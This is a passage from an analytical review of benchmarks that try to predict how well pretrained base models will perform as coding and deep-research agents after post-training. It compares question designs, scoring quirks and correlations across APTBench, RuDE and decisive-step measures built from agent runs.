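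Bug-location questions, which definitely have four options, are little better. Twelve of the fourteen models score within two standard errors of 25%, and only Seed-OSS-36B and Kimi K2, both at 33.57%, are clearly above it. The wrong answers overlap with the right one, so a model may locate the bug and still have to guess which neighbouring lines the human developer changed. Together the two types make up 36% of the questions, and for most models they add mostly noise. The fix-patch questions separate the stronger models better, with scores from 34.91% for Seed-OSS-36B to 65.95% for Kimi K2, but the three smaller Qwen models all score about 25%.

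Low scores can also come from flawed questions. In a later audit of *APTBench*, Yu and colleagues judged that 43.2% of the multiple-choice questions they examined were invalid. For their own patch questions, they used the task's tests to determine which option is right.

GLM-4.5's score of 0.00 on next commands probably doesn't reflect its ability to write them. Its smaller sibling GLM-4.5-Air scores 26.97%, and every other model scores at least 11.20%. GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters and writes 43.17% of the setup commands correctly, the best result of all fourteen models. Under exact match, a stray character in front of every command could produce the zero. A fault in handling long inputs could also produce it, and GLM-4.5 does worse than GLM-4.5-Air on the next-plan questions too, which are equally long. A developer who saw only GLM-4.5's average would not notice the problem, even though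 replacing the zero with GLM-4.5-Air's score would raise that average from 40.3 to 43.6 and move GLM-4.5 from below Qwen3-8B to above it.

Exact match also limits the scores models can reach on the two command types, because the context often doesn't determine the next command. In one example from Qin and colleagues, the plan is to install the required dependencies, and the previous commands have installed several Python packages one at a time. The correct next command installs a package called requests, but nothing in the prompt points to that package, so a model can get it right only by guessing or by having seen the README. This may be why no model exceeds 43.17% on setup commands, even though the commands are short.

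### Does size or training data explain the scores?

Qin and colleagues conclude that agent ability in base models appears only above "a fundamental parameter size threshold". Across the four Qwen3 models they compare, the average score rises from 24.27 at 1.7 billion parameters to 38.75 at 4 billion, then only to 41.62 at 8 billion. The 30-billion-parameter model, which uses 3 billion parameters for each token, averages 41.60.

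Two question types, setup plans and setup errors, account for 70% of the jump in the average from the 1.7B to the 4B model. Scores rise by 36 points on setup plans and by 45 on setup errors. Both types use answer options with steps out of order, missing or added. On next commands, where the model has to write its answer, the score rises steadily, by five points from 1.7B to 4B and by another five from 4B to 8B.

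The question format may explain part of the jump. Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM3-3B each answered 25 of the 147 setup-error questions correctly. This could be a coincidence, but it would also happen if both models always chose the same letter. A small model might be able to work out the setup problem but not match the best option to its letter. Scoring each option by the probability of its text instead of its letter would help tell these explanations apart.

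Other results also count against a fixed size threshold. Gemma3-27B (34.69) and Llama4-Scout, with 109 billion parameters (34.86), both score below Qwen3-4B. Two months after *APTBench*, Tencent's *Youtu-LLM* reported results on the same 3,727 questions for a new base model with 1.96 billion parameters. It scored 37.9, close to Qwen3-4B at 41.9 and well above Qwen3-1.7B at 25.1. Llama3.1-8B scored 23.6, the lowest of the six models compared. Scores differ slightly between the two papers (*APTBench* gives Qwen3-4B 38.75), so only comparisons within one paper are safe. Size may well matter within one family trained on similar data, but these results don't show a fixed size below which models can't answer agent questions.

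Qin and colleagues' other conclusion, that training data is the most essential factor, fits these results better. They base it on the large differences between models of similar size and architecture. Qwen3-4B's average is 59% higher than SmolLM3-3B's, and GLM-4.5-Air's is 20% higher than Llama4-Scout's. Qin and colleagues attribute these gaps mainly to whether the developers tailored the pretraining data to agents.

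The data plausibly matter, but the comparison doesn't show that agent data in particular are responsible, because the models come from different companies and differ in the amount and quality of all their training data, including the number of exam-style questions. In Bilibili's experiment, adding instruction data was enough to raise the MMLU score.

The scores by question type also give little support to the idea that agent data caused the gap. If it did, the gap should be widest on the two types cut from agent logs, next plans and next commands. Yet Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B differ by a single question out of 241 on next commands, and about three quarters of the gap between their averages comes from setup plans and setup errors. GLM-4.5-Air, whose family Qin and colleagues cite as an example of agent-oriented pretraining, trails Llama4-Scout on both log-based types, by 10.7 points on next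 plans and 1.7 on next commands. These questions are also the longest in the set, and Qin and colleagues think that some models handle long inputs poorly. GLM-4.5-Air may therefore have learned how agents work but lose points for another reason. Settling this would require training one model with and without agent data, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the scores by question type.

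### Using the questions during training

*Youtu-LLM* used *APTBench* to evaluate its base model while training it on agent data. The team built 200 billion tokens of trajectories, including 70 billion for code and 60 billion for deep research. Trajectories made up about 60% of the data in the last stage of pretraining. Gains were larger when the trajectories came after training on long documents, perhaps because the model could then connect distant parts of a run.

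*Youtu-LLM* also extends the method to tools in general. It uses ACEBench and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which test whether a model can call the right function with the right arguments, and splits their tasks into two kinds of question. In 894 multiple-choice questions, the model reads a context and selects a tool from a list. In 2,103 text completion tasks, it receives the context and the correct tool, and writes the parameters. In the parse_port task, for example, the model might have to choose between `bash` and `submit` after a failed test in one question, and write the command for `bash` in another. The split shows whether a model fails at choosing tools or at writing parameters. It doesn't show how these errors combine, because a real agent that chooses the wrong tool never fills in the parameters of the right one.

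A further 3,747 questions apply the idea to mathematics. For planning, the model picks which of five skills a problem mainly requires. For action, it solves a small calculation whose wrong options contain altered numbers or operators. For a third ability, feedback, it judges whether a complete solution is correct. This partly tests whether a model can check work, which an agent must do after each of its own steps, but guessing gives the right answer to a true-or-false question half the time, so scores can't be compared between subjects. Qwen3-1.7B scores 59.9 in mathematics and 25.1 in code. Gemma3-4B scores almost the same in mathematics, 59.8, but 32.8 in code.

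The more developers use a benchmark to track training, the greater the risk that its score will rise without the later agent improving. Qin and colleagues note that their method could also produce pretraining data on a large scale. Training on such data would give the model practice at spotting damaged plans and closing brackets with a letter, which would raise the score even if the later agent were no better. *Youtu-LLM* reports searching its science and code data for benchmark text and removing any matches. This catches copied questions, but not new questions of the same form.

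## Deep research tasks turned into questions

Deep research has no equivalent of the test suite used in code repair, where a benchmark builder can safely use a patch that fails the repository's tests as a wrong answer. Someone looking for the birthplace of a bridge's designer could start by searching for the bridge, the designer's firm or a list of engineers, and no program can mark one of these searches as right and the other two as wrong. Two good reports on the same question may also differ in structure, sources and conclusions. Some research questions have a short, known answer, but matching it confirms only the final answer, not the searches that led to it.

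Turning deep research tasks into multiple-choice questions requires another way to decide which options are wrong. In the research half of *APTBench*, Qin and colleagues again make wrong options by damaging copies of a good answer, here a step, plan or report from a capable source. In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) have a language model check each answer against a list of criteria.

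### Choosing the next step

The research half of *APTBench* has 2,255 questions of five types. The last column of the table gives the score expected from random guessing.

| Question type | English | Chinese | Length (tokens) | What the model does | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step | 614 | 417 | 4–16K | Picks one of six | 16.7% |
| Final answer | 212 | 138 | 4–16K | Writes a short answer | – |
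| Report plan | 298 | 0 | 4–16K | Picks one of seven | 14.3% |
| Best report | 111 | 103 | 32–128K | Picks one of four | 25% |
| Supported statements | 173 | 189 | 32–128K | Picks one to three of six | 2.4% |

The first two types come from InfoDeepSeek, a benchmark of questions whose short, verified answers take several rounds of searching and reading to find. Qin and colleagues had agents built on DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini-2.5-Flash attempt the questions, and discarded runs whose answer didn't match the reference. Human reviewers then checked that each remaining answer followed from the pages the agent had found, because the model may have answered from memory.

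Every step of a surviving run becomes a question with six options. The model receives the task, the run so far and descriptions of three tools, which search the web, open a page and end the task. One option is the step the agent took. A language model wrote the other five, following rules that depend on whether the agent searched, opened a page or stopped.

An invented example is the question "Which river flows through the birthplace of the engineer who designed the Larkholm Bridge?" The agent's first search shows that Ada Venn designed the bridge, so it should next search for her birthplace. That search returns a link to her biography, which the agent should open. Once it has found the river, it should stop. For each rule, the table gives a wrong option at these three points.

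| Kind of error | Right step: search for the birthplace | Right step: open the biography | Right step: stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful page | Open a guide to Larkholm's hotels | Open a guide to Larkholm's hotels | Open another page about the river |
| Moving on too early | Search for the river before finding the birthplace | Search for the river without reading the biography | – |
| Stopping too early | End the task | End the task | – |
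| Needless search | Search again for the bridge's designer | Repeat the birthplace search in other words | Search again for the river |
| Arguments that don't fit the step | Plan to find the birthplace, but search for "Larkholm Bridge length" | Open the biography, but ask when the bridge opened | – |
| Faulty tool call | Use an argument called `query` where the tool expects `text` | Add an argument the tool doesn't have | Call `complete_task` instead of `task_complete` |

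Some wrong options are faulty tool calls, which a model can rule out by comparing them with the tool descriptions, without understanding the question. Other wrong options are steps a careful researcher might take. For example, it is sensible to open a second page to confirm the river, but only stopping is scored as correct.

The model that writes the wrong options is told to avoid steps that could also be correct, but it can rely only on its own judgement. A real run that Qin and colleagues print shows why this is difficult. The question asks which agrarian university the president elected in Abkhazia in 2025 attended. Some search results say he entered Abkhazian State University, and others say he graduated from an agrarian university in Saratov. The agent stops searching and gives the Saratov answer, which is correct, but reading one more page to reconcile the two accounts would also have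 been reasonable.

In the final-answer questions, the model reads a complete run and writes the answer. A human check ensures that the answer is somewhere in the text, so these questions test reading rather than the ability to do the research. Small models score almost as well as larger ones of the same family. Qwen3-1.7B gets 30.66% of the English answers exactly right and Qwen3-30B-A3B gets 32.55%, a difference of four questions. Final-answer questions make up 16% of all questions but four of the eleven scores that Qin and colleagues average, because each is scored by both exact match and ROUGE.

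### Plans, reports and citations

The plan questions are based on Researchy Questions, a collection of broad English questions with a standard plan for each. Qin and colleagues chose plans with more than five steps, organised as main questions with sub-questions. A rule-based program then made six damaged versions of each plan.

The report questions use reports that commercial agents such as Claude Deep Research and Doubao Deep Research wrote for DeepResearch Bench tasks. A language model rewrote each report three times at about the original length, introducing a different kind of flaw each time. In the citation questions, the model being tested gets a report, a web page that the report cites, and six statements, and must pick out the statements that the page supports.

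Suppose the task is to advise the town of Larkholm whether to repair or replace its bridge. The standard plan covers the bridge's condition, then the costs, then a recommendation. According to the report, inspectors found cracks in 14 of 60 girders, so the town banned lorries.

| Question type | Degradation | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Report plan | Change the order | Put the recommendation before the bridge's condition, and shuffle the sub-questions |
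| Report plan | Exchange sub-questions | Put repair costs under condition and inspection results under costs |
| Report plan | Delete a sub-question | Leave out what repairs would cost |
| Report plan | Add a sub-question | Ask about the town's summer festival |
| Best report | Less accurate | "Inspectors found cracks in some girders" |
| Best report | Illogical | "The ban on lorries caused the cracks" |
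| Best report | Less readable | Break up paragraphs and add spelling mistakes |
| Best report | Missing key points | Discuss only repair, with extra detail to keep the length |
| Supported statements | Take a claim from elsewhere in the report | "A new bridge would take four years to build", which the inspection page doesn't mention |
| Supported statements | Alter a supported claim | "Inspectors found cracks in 40 of 60 girders" |

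A plan with one sub-question removed or added isn't necessarily worse, and it counts as wrong only because it differs from the standard plan. The options also reveal the answer in the same way as the damaged setup plans for software. The reports have this problem too, because a passage spoiled in one copy is usually intact in the other three.

The answer key for the citation questions relies on the report's own citations. If the agent that wrote the report cited a page that doesn't support the claim, the key is wrong unless a human reviewer caught the error.

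### Long inputs in the average

The fourteen base models' scores range from 25.07 for Llama3.2-3B to 66.42 for DeepSeek-V3.1. The table shows scores for six of the models, in per cent. Columns refer to English questions unless marked as Chinese. The last column averages only the seven scores from the shorter questions.

| Base model | Next step | Final answer (exact) | Plan | Best report | Statements | Statements (Chinese) | Average | Average, shorter questions |
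|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.09 | 30.66 | 20.13 | 27.27 | 9.83 | 0.53 | 28.52 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73.13 | 32.55 | 63.09 | 54.55 | 16.76 | 8.47 | 45.55 | 53.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.64 | 43.87 | 79.19 | 40.91 | 15.03 | 12.17 | 53.12 | 66.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | 85.50 | 44.81 | 84.90 | 57.27 | 31.21 | 5.82 | 58.64 | 67.9 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 81.60 | 43.87 | 86.24 | 90.00 | 42.20 | 10.58 | 61.56 | 65.2 |
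| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.04 | 45.28 | 88.26 | 94.55 | 54.34 | 25.40 | 66.42 | 66.7 |

The ranking at the top depends almost entirely on the long questions, which cover reports and citations and make up a quarter of the total. DeepSeek-V3.1 leads Kimi K2 by 13.3 points overall but by only 0.2 on the shorter questions. Without the long questions, GLM-4.5 moves from fourth place to first, and the five strongest models (DeepSeek-V3 and the four large models in the table other than Qwen) are within three points of one another.

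These inputs run from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, and the prompts include two or three solved examples. Qin and colleagues truncate any input that exceeds a model's limit, so a model with a lower limit may not see some of the text it has to judge. They find that results agree more closely with later coding-agent scores when they leave these questions out.

Length alone doesn't explain Kimi K2's low score on the report questions, because the model has the best score of all fourteen on the next-command questions for software, which fall in the same length range. A model can often guess the next command from the last few steps of a log, but to choose a report it must compare passages tens of thousands of tokens apart. Kimi K2's low score could come from trouble comparing such distant passages rather than from poor judgement of reports.

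The citation scores are low partly because a model gets credit only if it judges all six statements in a question correctly. If it judges each statement correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it scores p⁶, which is 26% at p = 0.8 and 53% at p = 0.9. By this estimate, DeepSeek-V3.1, which scores 25.40% in Chinese and 54.34% in English, judges about 80% and 90% of individual statements correctly. Qwen3-1.7B answers only one of the 189 Chinese questions correctly, which is worse than guessing and suggests trouble with the answer format.

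All fourteen models do worse on the Chinese citation questions than on the English ones. Weak Chinese is an unlikely cause, at least for the stronger models. GLM-4.5 scores 79.14% on Chinese next steps and 75.73% on Chinese reports, but 5.82% on Chinese citations. The cause may be a problem with the web pages or the answer key.

### From picking an answer to writing one

To write a research report, a model has to decide what to cover, combine material from many pages and keep every claim tied to its source over thousands of words. In the report questions, another system has already done this work. DeepSeek-V3.1's 94.55% shows that it can usually find the undamaged report, but not whether a model trained from it could write one, which is what a developer wants to know.

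Li and colleagues argue that the two abilities go together. Their method, RuDE (rubric-based discriminative evaluation), uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer to a particular question must meet. For a prompt x with a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, they define a base model's score as the share of pairs for which

log P(y⁺ | x) > log P(y⁻ | x).

They reason from preference tuning that a base model which already prefers the better answers needs to change less, so it should do better after post-training.

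Unlike this formula, the test they describe shows the model two solved examples and then both answers, labelled A and B, and the model has to pick the better one. A model could choose the right letter and still be very unlikely to write that answer itself. Li and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that a model may recognise quality without being able to produce it, and call a good score necessary but not sufficient.

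To build each pair, Gemini-3-Pro writes an answer, GPT-4.1 checks it against every criterion, and Gemini revises it until it meets them all. Gemini then writes a second answer of similar length that breaks a chosen number of criteria, and GPT-4.1 confirms that it breaks those and no others. This produced 28,683 pairs from four benchmarks, which cover medical advice (HealthBench), legal and financial work (PRBench), complex instructions (AdvancedIF) and writing (WritingBench). The researchers checked 100 pairs themselves and agreed with the labels on 92% of them.

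In one pair, a pharmacist asks about an antibiotic dose for an 85-year-old patient with weak kidneys. Both answers advise against the drug and recommend the same safer combination. The answer labelled "better" includes the question of whether the infection is resistant to the drugs, as one criterion requires. The answer labelled "worse" leaves that out, but only it recommends hearing and balance tests. A pharmacist might reasonably prefer either. As Yu and colleagues point out, the labels are based on a model's judgement, not on tests.

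### Finding the flaw by style

Editing an answer to make it worse can leave clues that reveal the edit. Li and colleagues tested this by having a model find the passage relevant to one criterion and rewrite only that passage so that it broke the criterion. Base models easily picked the better answer, with Qwen3-30B-A3B scoring 79.2% and the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B scoring 80.6%. The researchers attribute this to "stitching artifacts", such as sudden changes of tone and references that no longer point to anything. The test hardly separates the two models because both can use these clues.

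The same objection applies to the damaged reports in *APTBench*. Qin and colleagues asked for copies that mostly matched the original, but they don't describe a repeated check like the one in RuDE. Some of the flaws, such as spelling mistakes and broken paragraphs, are deliberately stylistic. But the clues can't be obvious to every model, because several score close to the 25% expected from guessing. Llama4-Scout, for example, gets 34.55% in English and 26.21% in Chinese. Separate scores for each kind of flaw would help to settle the matter. If strong models find the misspelt reports but miss those that reverse cause and effect, their high scores are weak evidence of research ability.

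Avoiding edits altogether made the task too hard. When Li and colleagues sampled 32 natural answers to each question and paired the best with the worst, GPT-5 picked the better of its own answers only 27.1% of the time. Random guessing would score about 50%, so difficulty alone cannot explain the result. Qwen2.5-7B also scores below chance in the main results, averaging 41.4% on pairs with the largest number of broken criteria. Li and colleagues do not explain these low scores in their discussion of the results. They may count unreadable outputs as errors, in which case the score partly measures whether a model can follow the answer format.

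Accuracy depends heavily on how many flaws the worse answer has. When it breaks only one criterion, the sixteen base models average between 46.9% and 53.2% on the four benchmarks, about the same as guessing. Most of these models would miss a single false figure in a research report, even though that can be the error that matters.

### Correlations and a small training test

The sixteen base models range from 4 billion to about a trillion parameters. Li and colleagues compared their RuDE scores with the post-trained versions' scores on the original benchmarks, and report Pearson correlations above 0.9, including 0.91 on AdvancedIF. They also tried perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. Perplexity did equally well on AdvancedIF, at 0.93, but had almost no correlation with later scores on HealthBench, at 0.04. Evaluating all sixteen models took about 100 GPU-hours,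 far less than post-training them.

Such a wide range of sizes makes high correlations easier to get. The early and later tests also share their questions and rubrics, which makes RuDE a close match for the outcome it predicts. This helps a developer who knows which benchmark matters, but the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

Li and colleagues also trained three of the base models with reinforcement learning on HealthBench, using the rubrics to set the reward. This is a more direct test, because all three received the same kind of training. After 200 steps, Qwen2.5-14B scored highest, Qwen3-4B second and Qwen2.5-7B lowest, as predicted by their RuDE scores on HealthBench (63.6%, 53.9% and 40.7%).

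A random ranking of the three models would be correct one time in six. Ranking by size would also have put the 14B model first, so the useful evidence is that the smaller Qwen3-4B beat Qwen2.5-7B, as RuDE predicted. But Qwen3-4B also belongs to a newer generation, and a developer might have chosen it for that reason.

RuDE doesn't test deep research. PRBench comes closest, with its long professional answers, but none of the four benchmarks has the model search for sources or decide when it has read enough.

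### The missing comparison for research agents

A direct test would score several base models on research tasks, post-train them, and check whether they rank in the same order on a research benchmark. Neither *APTBench* nor RuDE does this. Qin and colleagues found no widely accepted benchmark for deep research, so they compared base models' scores on their research questions with the post-trained models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

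Other studies supply parts of the comparison. In the main results of their 2026 paper, Qin and colleagues give BrowseComp-Plus scores for six base models but not for the post-trained versions. Su and colleagues fine-tuned two base models on the same data and compared the resulting agents on BrowseComp, but they based the comparison on the models' training rather than on an early research score. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* also uses part of BrowseComp as a benchmark, and describes fine-tuning two models on the same set of about 430,000 trajectories, some from search tasks.

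These studies do not show whether a base model that does well on research questions becomes a better research agent. A developer could test this with existing materials by scoring a set of base models on *APTBench*'s research questions, fine-tuning them all on the same search trajectories, and running the resulting agents on BrowseComp-Plus.

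## Scoring the model at the step that solves the task

Code repair tasks have tests, unlike deep research tasks, and Yu and colleagues use these tests to build three measures for base models. They take runs in which a strong agent solved a task, find the step at which the tests first pass, and examine how well a base model handles that step.

The method starts from the coverage principle, the idea that a good base model already gives some probability to the behaviour that post-training will later select. On this view, the model doesn't have to produce the right action often, as long as post-training can find it and make it more likely. Successful runs by the best current agents provide examples of this behaviour, and the tests show which action completed the fix.

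Scoring a given answer can also reveal an ability that doesn't show in what a model writes. According to Yu and colleagues, Hewitt and colleagues found in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) that pretrained models rank an instruction's true answer far above a mismatched one, even when their own answers are poor. This is possible because the correct answer is only one of many continuations a model might write. After "Please fix this bug", a base model might put most of its probability on thousands of further bug reports and give the correct fix one chance in a thousand. Ten samples would then miss the fix 99% of the time, but scoring the fix directly would still distinguish this model from one that gives it one chance in a million.

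### Finding the decisive step

Let C be the set of steps at which the agent changed code, and let P≤T be the cumulative patch, meaning all code changes from the start of the run up to and including step T. V(P) is 1 if the task's tests pass with patch P, and 0 otherwise. The decisive step is

T* = min{T ∈ C : V(P≤T) = 1},

the earliest code-changing step at which the cumulative patch passes.

Suppose in the parse_port task the agent finds the function, reads it and runs the failing test in steps 1 to 3. In step 4 it adds `text = text.lstrip()`, which removes spaces only from the left. The test fails again in step 5, so the agent changes `lstrip` to `strip` in step 6. The test passes in step 7, and the agent submits in step 8. Only steps 4 and 6 change code, and the test first passes after step 6, so step 6 is decisive. Yu and colleagues call the agent's response at this step the golden action.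 The base model receives the task and steps 1 to 5, including the failed attempt.

The evaluation scores only the decisive step, where the tests first pass, because the tests don't show whether the other steps were good choices. The agent could have read a different file in step 2 and done just as well, so a model that predicts step 2 exactly may only be imitating the agent's habits. Edits after the decisive step may have nothing to do with the task. But the decisive step isn't always the most difficult one. If a fix needs changes in three files, the tests may first pass when the agent adds a forgotten import, long after it worked out the solution.

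Yu and colleagues collected runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 in a small harness called mini-swe-agent. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified; SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks of the kind found in companies; and DeepSWE, which has original tasks in several programming languages. To find the decisive step, a program replays the recorded commands in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the task's environment, then extracts the cumulative patch and runs the tests. If a replayed command doesn't match the record, the program raises an error, because otherwise the base model could read a log that no longer matches the files. The program also distinguishes tests that fail from tests that cannot run.

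Running the tests uses the most resources, so the program searches by bisection. It first tests the patch after the last code change and discards the run if that patch fails. Otherwise it tests the middle change, then the middle of whichever half must contain the switch from failing to passing, and so on. For a run with sixteen code changes, this takes five test runs including the initial check, compared with up to sixteen if the changes were tested in order.

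Bisection assumes that once the tests pass, they keep passing. This assumption fails if an agent fixes the bug, breaks the fix while tidying up, and then repairs it. If the tests pass after the first of four changes, fail after the second and third, and pass after the fourth, bisection returns the fourth. The golden action is still valid because that change turns failing tests into passing ones. But the prefix now contains an earlier working fix, which the base model may only have to restore. The program can also check every change in order, but Yu and colleagues used bisection for all the decisive steps in their paper.

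### The probability of the recorded action

Decisive-Action BPB measures how probable a base model finds the golden action, given everything before it. Let t₁, t₂, … be the tokens of the prefix followed by the action, S the positions of the tokens to score, and |B| the number of bytes in the scored text. For a model θ,

L(θ) = −Σ log₂ p_θ(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁), summed over j in S,

BPB(θ) = L(θ) / |B|.

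L is the action's negative log probability under the model, in bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a lower score is better. Models split text into tokens differently, but the action has the same number of bytes for every model, which makes their scores comparable.

Suppose the harness has an editing command that inserts a line, and the golden action is `add net/config.py:13 text = text.strip()`, which is 40 bytes long. A base model might need 2 bits for the file and line number, 3 bits for the choice of `strip()` and 1 bit for everything else. The total is 6 bits, which is a probability of 1 in 64, and the score is 6/40 = 0.15. A model that needs 12 bits gives the action a probability of 1 in 4,096 and scores 0.30. On real runs from SWE-bench Pro, Nemotron-Nano scores 0.149 and Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B scores 0.092.

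At 0.15 bits per byte, a 400-byte action has a total loss of 60 bits, which is a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁸. That is too small to measure by sampling, but a single pass over the text is enough to calculate it.

The score should not depend on a model's familiarity with a particular chat format. Yu and colleagues therefore write every run in the same plain-text format and leave the fixed formatting out of the sum. They score the agent's explanation, the tool's name and its arguments, but not the speaker labels or the brackets, quotation marks and field names of the JSON around the call. This formatting stays in the model's context. Masking the tool-call formatting improved agreement with later agent scores for all three sources of runs. The gain was largest on SWE-bench Verified, where the decisive step often comes early. Yu and colleagues suggest that in these cases the prefix contains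 too few tool calls for a base model to predict the format.

A likelihood score does not measure whether the action works. Replacing `strip` with `lstrip` in the example adds one letter and might barely change the score, but it would make the test fail.

### Choosing between passing and failing edits

Patch MCQ puts the golden action next to three other actions that fail the tests when applied at the same point. The wrong options come from seven other post-trained models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In the parse_port run, the wrong options might add `text.strip()` without storing the result, strip the text after the check, or remove only the letter x. Unlike the damaged plans in *APTBench*, these are mistakes that models actually made.

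The evaluator shows the base model the prefix and all four options and reads off the letter probabilities. To cancel any preference for one letter, Yu and colleagues ask each question four times and rotate the options so that each appears once under every letter. If p_r(o) is the probability of option o's letter in rotation r, after rescaling the four letters to sum to 1, the option's final score is

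p̄(o) = ¼ [p₀(o) + p₁(o) + p₂(o) + p₃(o)].

The model's answer is the option with the highest average probability over the four rotations. Suppose a model gives the right option twice the weight of each wrong one, but also triples the weight of whichever option is labelled A. When a wrong option is labelled A, it gets 43% and the right one gets 29%, so the model gives the wrong answer. Over the four rotations, the right option averages 38% and each wrong option 21%.

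Rotation changes the results by more than the gap between neighbouring models. On the DeepSWE questions, it raises mean accuracy from 37.2% to 41.1%, but individual models' scores change by anywhere from −0.5 to +8.1 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads Tencent's Hy3-Preview by 2.8 points on a single reading but trails it by 0.5 after all four readings. With 756 questions, chance could easily produce even the 2.8-point gap.

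The DeepSWE set is balanced so that the right answer is equally often the longest, second-longest, third-longest and shortest option. Always choosing the longest therefore scores 25%, the same as guessing. A base model might still recognise the right answer by its style, because the golden action comes from the agent that wrote the prefix, while the wrong options come from other models.

Results from another scoring method suggest that this clue is weak, at least on DeepSWE. Yu and colleagues also scored each option separately in bits per byte and counted the lowest-scoring option as the model's choice. If the golden action stood out as the natural continuation of the agent's style, this method should find it easily, but the ten models picked it only 26.9% of the time on average, barely above chance. They picked it 36.7% of the time on the SWE-bench Verified questions, so style or some other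 clue may matter more there.

Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the ten models at separate scoring on DeepSWE, picks the golden action only 28.3% of the time. A low Decisive-Action BPB on a correct edit is therefore weak evidence that the model can tell that edit from a broken one. The score probably reflects how well the model predicts competent agent work in general, including the agent's explanation and the surrounding code.

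### Letting the model finish the run

Prefix-conditioned pass@K measures whether a base model can write a working fix itself. The harness replays the run up to the decisive step, restores the files and lets the base model take over for at most three steps. The final patch counts as a success if it passes the tests, even if it differs completely from the golden action. The model gets K attempts at each task and solves the task if at least one succeeds.

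The base model uses the harness through the connecting program described earlier, which Yu and colleagues call a bridge. The program builds its prompt from four parts, in this order:

| Part of the prompt | Content in the parse_port run |
|---|---|
| Transcript | The task and steps 1 to 5 as plain text, with a label before each entry |
| Instruction | A line stating that the investigation is complete and asking for one action that edits the source code |
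| Turn header | `Assistant (tool call):` |
| Opened action | `[{"`, the first characters of a tool call in JSON |

The base model continues from the open quotation mark. The bridge adds the opening characters back to the start of the output, parses the call and passes it to the harness. If the harness expects a shell command instead of JSON, the bridge opens a command block. No other model repairs the output, so the base model must complete a valid call itself.

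Opening the action in advance also cut the share of outputs that merely repeated the instruction from 19% to 8%. Half of the outputs still contained no parseable action, but if each attempt has an independent 50% chance of starting with a valid action, at least one of eight attempts will do so 99.6% of the time. At 27%, the rate without the opened action, this happens 92% of the time. A higher K therefore makes the score depend less on formatting and more on whether the model can write the fix.

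This measure takes much more computation than the other two. With 120 DeepSWE tasks and K = 32, a developer has to run and test 3,840 attempts for each base model. In one set of 352 attempts, repeating the prefix took 48% of the running time. Yu and colleagues cut the prefix time by 96% on ten tasks by saving both the files and the conversation at the decisive step. Both are needed, because the harness would run the commands again to rebuild a missing conversation, and without the saved files the model would edit the original code while reading a log that describes changes to it.

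### Results on ten base models

Yu and colleagues applied the three measures to ten base models and compared the rankings with the scores of the post-trained versions. These are the Spearman correlations when the prefixes come from DeepSWE:

| Measure | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive-Action BPB | 0.964 | 0.976 | 0.833 |
| Patch MCQ | 0.867 | 0.927 | 0.796 |
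| Prefix-conditioned pass@32 | 0.951 | 0.945 | 0.930 |

All three measures correlate more strongly with SWE-bench Verified than RepoBench XFirst, the best of the short coding tests, which has a correlation of 0.830. For Patch MCQ, the models could write up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning before answering. Without reasoning, its correlation with SWE-bench Verified is 0.806.

The scores of individual models show where the agreement comes from. The table gives percentages, and the last three columns use DeepSWE prefixes.

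| Base model | Post-trained, SWE-bench Verified | Patch MCQ | pass@8 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.6 | 50.3 | 37.5 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.0 | 44.2 | 28.3 | 40.0 |
| Hy3-Preview | 78.0 | 50.8 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Kimi-K2 | 71.3 | 40.5 | 14.2 | 21.7 |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 70.7 | 46.1 | 12.5 | 26.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 69.2 | 38.8 | 17.5 | 25.0 |
| Nemotron-Super | 60.5 | 41.2 | 5.8 | 14.2 |
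| GLM-4.5-Air | 57.6 | 35.6 | 8.3 | 10.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 52.0 | 34.8 | 4.2 | 10.8 |
| Nemotron-Nano | 38.8 | 28.7 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

Much of the agreement comes from separating the four weakest models from the other six. Within the top six, the rank correlation falls to 0.60 for Patch MCQ and 0.78 for pass@32. Some differences are also very small. At K = 32, Qwen wrongly ranks above Kimi-K2 by four tasks out of 120.

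With only ten models, the correlations are uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.84 to 0.99 for Decisive-Action BPB on SWE-bench Verified, and 0.51 to 0.97 for Patch MCQ. Yu and colleagues give no intervals and treat the figures as descriptive. The results also depend on the source of the runs. With SWE-bench Pro prefixes, the correlations with SWE-bench Verified are 0.96 for Decisive-Action BPB, 0.61 for Patch MCQ and 0.83 for pass@32. The appendix table with these figures also lists lower DeepSWE values than the main results for Patch MCQ (0.80) and pass@32 (0.93), with no explanation for the difference.

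Patch MCQ ranked these models no better than *APTBench*, despite the careful checking of its options. When Yu and colleagues ran *APTBench* on the same ten models, its software average correlated with SWE-bench Verified at 0.879 and its research average at 0.903, even though they found that many of its software questions were invalid. The main advantage of Patch MCQ is that its accuracy has a clear meaning, because the tests establish that one option works and the other three don't.

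Two models account for most of the weaker agreement on Terminal-Bench. Post-trained Kimi-K2 ranks fourth of the ten on SWE-bench Verified but eighth on Terminal-Bench, while Gemma rises from ninth to sixth. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models rank differently on the two benchmarks and suggest adding runs from command-line tasks. Their explanation fits the two measures that need less compute, but pass@32 reaches 0.930 with the same coding prefixes, so part of those two measures' shortfall may come from scoring fixed text instead of letting the model act.

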